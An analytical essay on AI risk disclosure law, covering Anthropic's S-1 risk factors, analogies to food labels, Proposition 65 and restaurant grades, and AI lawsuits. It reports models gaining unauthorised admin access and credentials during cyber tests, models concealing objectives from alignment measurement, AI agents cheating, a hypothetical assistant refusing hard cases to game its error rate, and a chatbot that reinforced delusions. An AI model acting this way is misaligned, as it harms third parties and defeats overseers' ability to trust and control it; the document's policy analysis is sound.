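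Disclosures of AI risk have grown faster in number than in detail. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 annual reports in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many of the disclosures were generic. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing a material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Once most large companies carry the same warning, its presence no longer helps investors tell them apart.

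### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was probably the company most likely to be specific about AI's dangers, because it presents concern about safety as a reason to trust it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. The risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) and run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length alone proves little, since companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

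Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is an extraordinary statement for a company's filing, but any other AI developer could print the same sentence, and the passages that Ortutay, Mills and Nolan quote attach no probability to it. The warnings also tend to end with the harm to shareholders. For example, Anthropic warns that if its models develop faster than its safety measures, this could lead to safety incidents that "could adversely affect our business".

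Other parts are much more specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A competitor could not reuse that paragraph in its own disclosure. Nolan also quotes the company's useful admission that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives.

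The law may help explain why incidents get more detail than forecasts. A company can mislead investors by describing a danger as only possible when it has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on that theory over a software flaw that had exposed users' data. Vague descriptions of past incidents can therefore create a legal risk that vague forecasts usually do not.

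Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot. Both descriptions seem fair, because Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compares it with the danger.

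A user would learn little from either kind of passage. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Securities law was never meant to inform the public about products. But a second prospectus written under similar rules would probably also combine precise accounts of past incidents with vague warnings about what might happen to the reader.

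### What a specific rule would need

A legislature that wanted better disclosures than boilerplate would have to start by naming a specific use. "Reading photographs of children's rashes" is narrow enough to test, but "health" is probably too broad. The duty to disclose could apply whenever a company advertises that use, or when its own data show that many people rely on the product for it.

Companies would also need a common metric, since otherwise each could choose its own denominator, as the Cybench audits show. They would have to report the date, exact version and setting with each result. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.1 was consistent on 49.7% of groups and Fable 5.2 on 73.7%, so a buyer would have learned very little from a figure for "Claude Fable 5".

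An independent tester is harder to arrange. Kelly and colleagues work for Google, tested Google's models and used one of them to grade the answers, though OpenAI's models took the top two places. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the tester and collecting the fee from developers, so that they couldn't switch testers after a bad result.

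The tester would also have to keep most of its photographs secret, because a developer could train its model on them. Drug trials don't have this problem, since publishing the test in advance doesn't change how a drug works. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions for this reason. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test, so a regulator would need its own access to the questions.

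A risk disclosure for an invented AI assistant might read, "Version 4.1 was tested on its standard setting in November 2026, using 1,000 rash photographs taken by parents. It was wrong in 60 of 500 cases on light skin and 110 of 500 on dark skin. It missed 4 of the 50 rashes that needed urgent care." A parent could compare these figures with another assistant's, and a journalist could ask why the error rate was nearly twice as high on dark skin.

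The miss rate for urgent cases is the most important number in the entry and the least certain. Four misses in 50 urgent cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%, so the tester would need several hundred more photographs of dangerous rashes to narrow that range. Collecting them would take money and time, but researchers know how to do it. They have no comparable way to measure the risk of catastrophe, and a rule that required a percentage for it would make a guess look like a trial result.

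## Whether disclosure changes companies when consumers ignore it

No company would want to publish the figures in the invented disclosure above, in which an assistant misread 110 of 500 rashes on dark skin. If a law required it to, the company might decide to improve the assistant first. The improvement would help every parent who used the assistant, including those who never saw the disclosure. Experiments on warnings can't detect this benefit, because they measure only what readers do.

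### Why a company might respond to a figure few people read

Suppose the assistant has a million subscribers who each pay $200 a year, and that better training would cost $3 million. If publishing the bad figure would drive away 2% of subscribers, the company would lose $4 million a year by leaving the assistant as it is, so it should pay for the training even though 98% of its customers wouldn't react. Even if no subscriber read the disclosure, a journalist could report the figure or a rival could put it in an advertisement. The company might also discover the problem only because the law required it to produce the figure.

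A disclosure that consumers ignore can push companies to improve their products only if better products get better disclosures. The notice in New York's vetoed accuracy bill would have been the same for every assistant, so no company could have avoided or softened it by reducing its assistant's mistakes.

### Recipes and diets

Food labels let researchers separate disclosure's effect on consumers from its effect on companies, because they can measure both what people eat and what companies put in the food. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries, with about two million observations.

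| What changed after labelling | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Vegetables consumed | +13.5% | 2.4% to 24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

The fall in trans fat is by far the largest change in the table, and it protected shoppers who never looked at a label. But the estimate comes from only three results, and labels may not explain all of the fall. New York City, for example, voted to restrict trans fat in restaurants in the same year that US food labels had to start listing it. Sodium fell much less, perhaps because salt is harder to remove without changing the taste, whereas companies could replace trans fat with other oils fairly easily.

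Consumers in these studies ate somewhat less fat and fewer calories when products had labels, so companies may have changed their recipes because they expected some customers to care. The results show that labels can change products much more than they change diets, but they don't show that labels would change products if nobody read them.

### Proposition 65 and the cancer warning nobody wants to print

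California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to more than a set level of any chemical the state lists as causing cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 chemicals. For a carcinogen, the threshold is usually the exposure that would cause one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime. A company that reduces exposure below the threshold doesn't have to warn anyone.

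*The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) argues that the drafters of California's Proposition 65 mainly wanted to push businesses to make safer products, not to inform shoppers. Enforcement doesn't depend on shoppers either, because any private person can sue over a missing warning without having been harmed, and keeps 25% of the penalty. By 2017 the law had led to more than 5,000 lawsuits and 22,000 formal threats to sue.

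Lawsuits over missing warnings can change products, as they did with jewellery in California. In 2004 the state's attorney general and two environmental groups sued major retailers for selling jewellery that contained lead without a warning. The 2006 settlement required more than 100 companies to reduce the lead and did not let them print a warning instead. The legislature wrote the limits into law that year. Some manufacturers then switched to cadmium, which is also toxic, and the legislature had to restrict that too.

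Polsky and Schwarzman call their article "intentionally lopsided" because they set out to document the law's benefits and not its costs. Later research by the same group gives a better idea of how common such changes are. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes interviews with 32 people at large manufacturers and retailers, 78% of whom said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 63% said it had also changed products they sold outside California. According to Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows*, 69% used the law to get information about ingredients from their suppliers. Jennifer Ohayon, who led the study, found that companies were "incredibly reluctant" to print that a product contained a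 carcinogen.

Interviews can explain why companies act, but people may exaggerate their employers' good deeds, and 32 interviews can't show how many products changed. In *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a national health survey that had measured chemicals in Americans' blood and urine between 1999 and 2016. For 11 chemicals that California listed during that period, they compared the change in Californians' levels with the change in other Americans' levels.

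Levels of several listed chemicals fell after listing, but by about as much outside California as inside it. Companies may have changed their products nationwide, as most of the manufacturers in the interviews claimed. Or the law may have had no effect, and something else, such as federal regulation or bad publicity, may have caused the decline. Levels of many unlisted chemicals fell too. Knox and colleagues favour the explanation that regulation, science and public awareness all contributed, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of Proposition 65.

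Factory emissions allow a cleaner test because, unlike products, they aren't shipped to other states. Polsky and Schwarzman cite a comparison by the Environmental Defense Fund, which found that emissions of listed chemicals fell considerably more in California than nationally in the law's first decade. The lawyer who described that result in print was also the law's main author, but the comparison is more persuasive than the national blood and urine data.

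The national data also suggest that some companies replaced one hazardous chemical with another. Median levels of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, fell by 15% after California listed it, while levels of bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that California listed only later, rose by 20%.

### Why the warnings spread anyway

Companies will redesign products to avoid Proposition 65 warnings, yet the warnings still appear on pet beds and refrigerators because they cost so little to add. Between 2018 and 2024, companies could use a short form that read "Cancer" or "Reproductive Harm", followed by a web address, without naming any chemical. OEHHA, the state agency in charge, found in its *Proposition 65 Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) that many businesses used the short form "prophylactically", to avoid lawsuits, on products that didn't need a warning.

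The agency wrote to 40 businesses, most of which used the short form, to ask what exposure they were warning about. Most of the businesses didn't identify an exposure that was likely to need a warning. One consumer reported that a pet-bed company had told her its product contained nothing harmful but that it had to put the warning on everything.

Private lawsuits probably encourage companies both to remove chemicals and to add unnecessary warnings. A lipstick company would lose customers if it printed "cancer" on the tube, so it removes the chemical. But a warning on a washing machine may not deter anyone, because shoppers have seen the same one on so many other products, and a sticker costs less than testing every component. As with risk factors in SEC filings, companies have reason to warn too much, because an extra warning costs almost nothing and omitting a necessary one can bring a lawsuit.

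California has responded by requiring the short form to name at least one chemical. The new rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but companies have until 2028 to comply (Green 2025, *Prop 65 Update*). A company must find out whether its product contains a listed chemical before it can name one.

The warning "AI can make mistakes" gives developers almost no reason to reduce mistakes, because every major assistant could display it without losing customers to a competitor.

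### The disputed success of restaurant grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the improvement in health, which suggests that restaurants also got cleaner. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% in 2003.

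Restaurant grading became the model case for disclosure. Daniel Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge*, notes that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated it as a promising exception to their general criticism of disclosure.

The health finding has since become doubtful. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the 20% drop in hospitalisations didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the southern part of the state before the grades appeared, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen as the outbreak faded, with or without grades.

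Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their conclusion but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles was statistically insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, though it was clear compared with central and northern California. A temporary regional outbreak would produce this pattern and seems the simpler explanation, but restaurants in nearby counties might also have improved, for instance because chains applied the same standards everywhere.

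The rise in inspection scores is better evidence that disclosure changed restaurants, but it isn't conclusive. Inspectors may have become more generous once losing a point could mean a restaurant lost its A. In an interview published by Stanford GSB (2005), Leslie warned against applying the lesson everywhere, predicting that health insurers graded in this way might chase the best grade even if it measured the wrong things. Something similar seems to have happened with public report cards on heart surgery. One 2003 study found that they left patients worse off because hospitals became choosier about whom they operated on.

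### Four conditions, and how AI compares

Each of the more successful cases has a measurable hazard, a fix the company can afford, a figure or label people can compare, and someone who watches for failures.

| Condition | Trans fat | Lead in jewellery | Restaurant hygiene | AI that reads rashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazard | Grams per serving | Amount of lead | Inspection score | Error rate, once someone builds the test |
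| Feasible fix | Other oils | Other metals | Cleaning and staff training | More varied training photographs, in part |
| Comparable figure | Same panel on every package | A warning or none | A letter in the window | None yet |
| Someone watching | Rivals and researchers | Plaintiffs who share the penalty | Inspectors and diners | Few people, for this task |

AI developers have responded to figures of this kind at least once. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's gender from their faces. *Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test and found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original test hadn't covered, misclassified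 31% and 23% of those women.

Five companies are too few to prove that publicity caused the improvement, though the difference between the two groups is striking. No law had required the companies to publish anything. Outsiders measured the error rates, named the companies and attracted press coverage, which suggests that an independent test can matter more than a company's own disclosure.

Other AI risks meet these conditions to varying degrees. Cheating by AI agents comes close to meeting them, because Gray Swan publishes comparable rates, and the very large gap between the best and worst models implies that developers can reduce it. Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot has no agreed measure, although a company could easily change features that encourage it. Catastrophic risk has no measured rate for a company to lower, so disclosure would have to push companies toward better safeguards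 and tests.

A company can also lower its published error rate without making its product any better at reading rashes. Suppose the invented assistant starts refusing the 100 hardest photographs of dark skin, 60 of which it would have misread. It now misreads 50 of the remaining 400, so its published error rate falls from 22% to 12.5%. A refusal might be the right answer for a parent who can see a doctor, but the assistant would now refuse many more people with dark skin. A disclosure rule would need to make companies report refusals as well as errors.

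AI disclosure also has no private plaintiffs with the incentives that Proposition 65 creates. California's SB 243 lets people sue companion-chatbot companies, but only if a violation has injured them. If anyone could sue over a missing AI disclosure, companies would take disclosure seriously, but they would probably also put defensive warnings on every product unless the law required specific figures.

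### When a disclosure becomes evidence

A published figure can also hurt a company in court. If an advertisement shows an assistant correctly identifying a rash, and the company's own report shows that it misreads one in five rashes on dark skin, a lawyer can use the report to challenge the advertisement. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies about this in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. They expect courts to compare the documents that new state transparency laws require with what companies tell customers and investors.

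The main example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to tell regulators what happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and ruled that the investors had alleged enough for key parts of the case to proceed. The judge did not decide whether Cruise had committed fraud.

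The judge also distinguished between two of Cruise's claims. "Fully driverless" was too vague to be false, since investors would take it to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. "Level 4" autonomy has a technical definition, so a court could test whether the cars met it. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a standard. That advice is sensible for a defendant but would leave customers with vaguer claims. A law that required a specific figure in the advertisement itself would prevent companies from relying on vague language alone.

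The threat of such cases could make companies correct their advertising or their products before anyone sues. It could also make them test less, since a company can't contradict a result it never obtained. The consulting firm Cornerstone Research, which Pao and colleagues cite, counted 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. But most users harmed by an assistant aren't shareholders and would have to rely on consumer-protection or product-liability law.

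### The eight states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They claim that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks.

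The states' cases against OpenAI center on deception. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, contrasted OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is safe with the harm she says it causes. News coverage of the suits focuses on what OpenAI said and how it designed the product, and doesn't mention a separate claim that the company failed to warn users.

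OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. They have reason to think such suits can work, because Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

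These allegations remain unproven. If the states win, other companies may respond by making fewer claims about safety, making their products safer, or displaying more warnings. Court-ordered safeguards would push OpenAI toward a safer product more directly than a penalty would.

### When a warning protects the company

A company that warns its users can later blame them for ignoring the warning. In November 2025, OpenAI did something like this in its response to the Raine family's lawsuit. It argued that Adam Raine had broken its rules, and cited terms of use in which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

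One court has already given weight to a chatbot's warnings. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be inaccurate and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The case was fairly harmless for users because the journalist checked, but the same reasoning would be more troubling if a court applied it to a frightened parent who didn't check.

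The best-known case in the other direction is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

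The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. Air Canada had in a sense disclosed the truth, one click away, but that did not protect it from liability. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

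*Moffatt* doesn't settle much about general-purpose assistants. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which a customer could reasonably expect it to get right. The tribunal also didn't rule on whether a prominent warning beside the answer would have protected the airline.

Failure-to-warn claims address that question more directly. A manufacturer can be liable if it doesn't reasonably warn of a foreseeable danger in its product and that failure causes harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a warning was missing or would have helped. The Raine family makes a similar claim against OpenAI. No US court appears to have given a final judgment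 on whether a chatbot's warnings were adequate.

The evidence on how little people heed warnings could help defendants in failure-to-warn cases, because a missing warning didn't cause the harm if the user would have ignored it. Some states avoid this problem by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning. A design-defect claim doesn't depend on whether the user would have read a warning. American courts often hold that a warning can't excuse a dangerous design when the company could reasonably have made the product safer.

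Whether a mandated warning protects a company from lawsuits depends partly on how the legislature writes the law. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs and barred states from imposing their own requirements on cigarette advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal law blocked smokers from suing over the lack of stronger warnings in advertisements after 1969, though they could still sue over fraud. Drug companies have less protection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld a verdict for a musician who had lost an arm after an injection, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label.

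California followed the drug model in SB 243, which states that its duties don't relieve a company of any others. If Congress replaced state AI warnings with a national one and left out such a provision, a company could display the required notice and then argue that users had no right to a better one.
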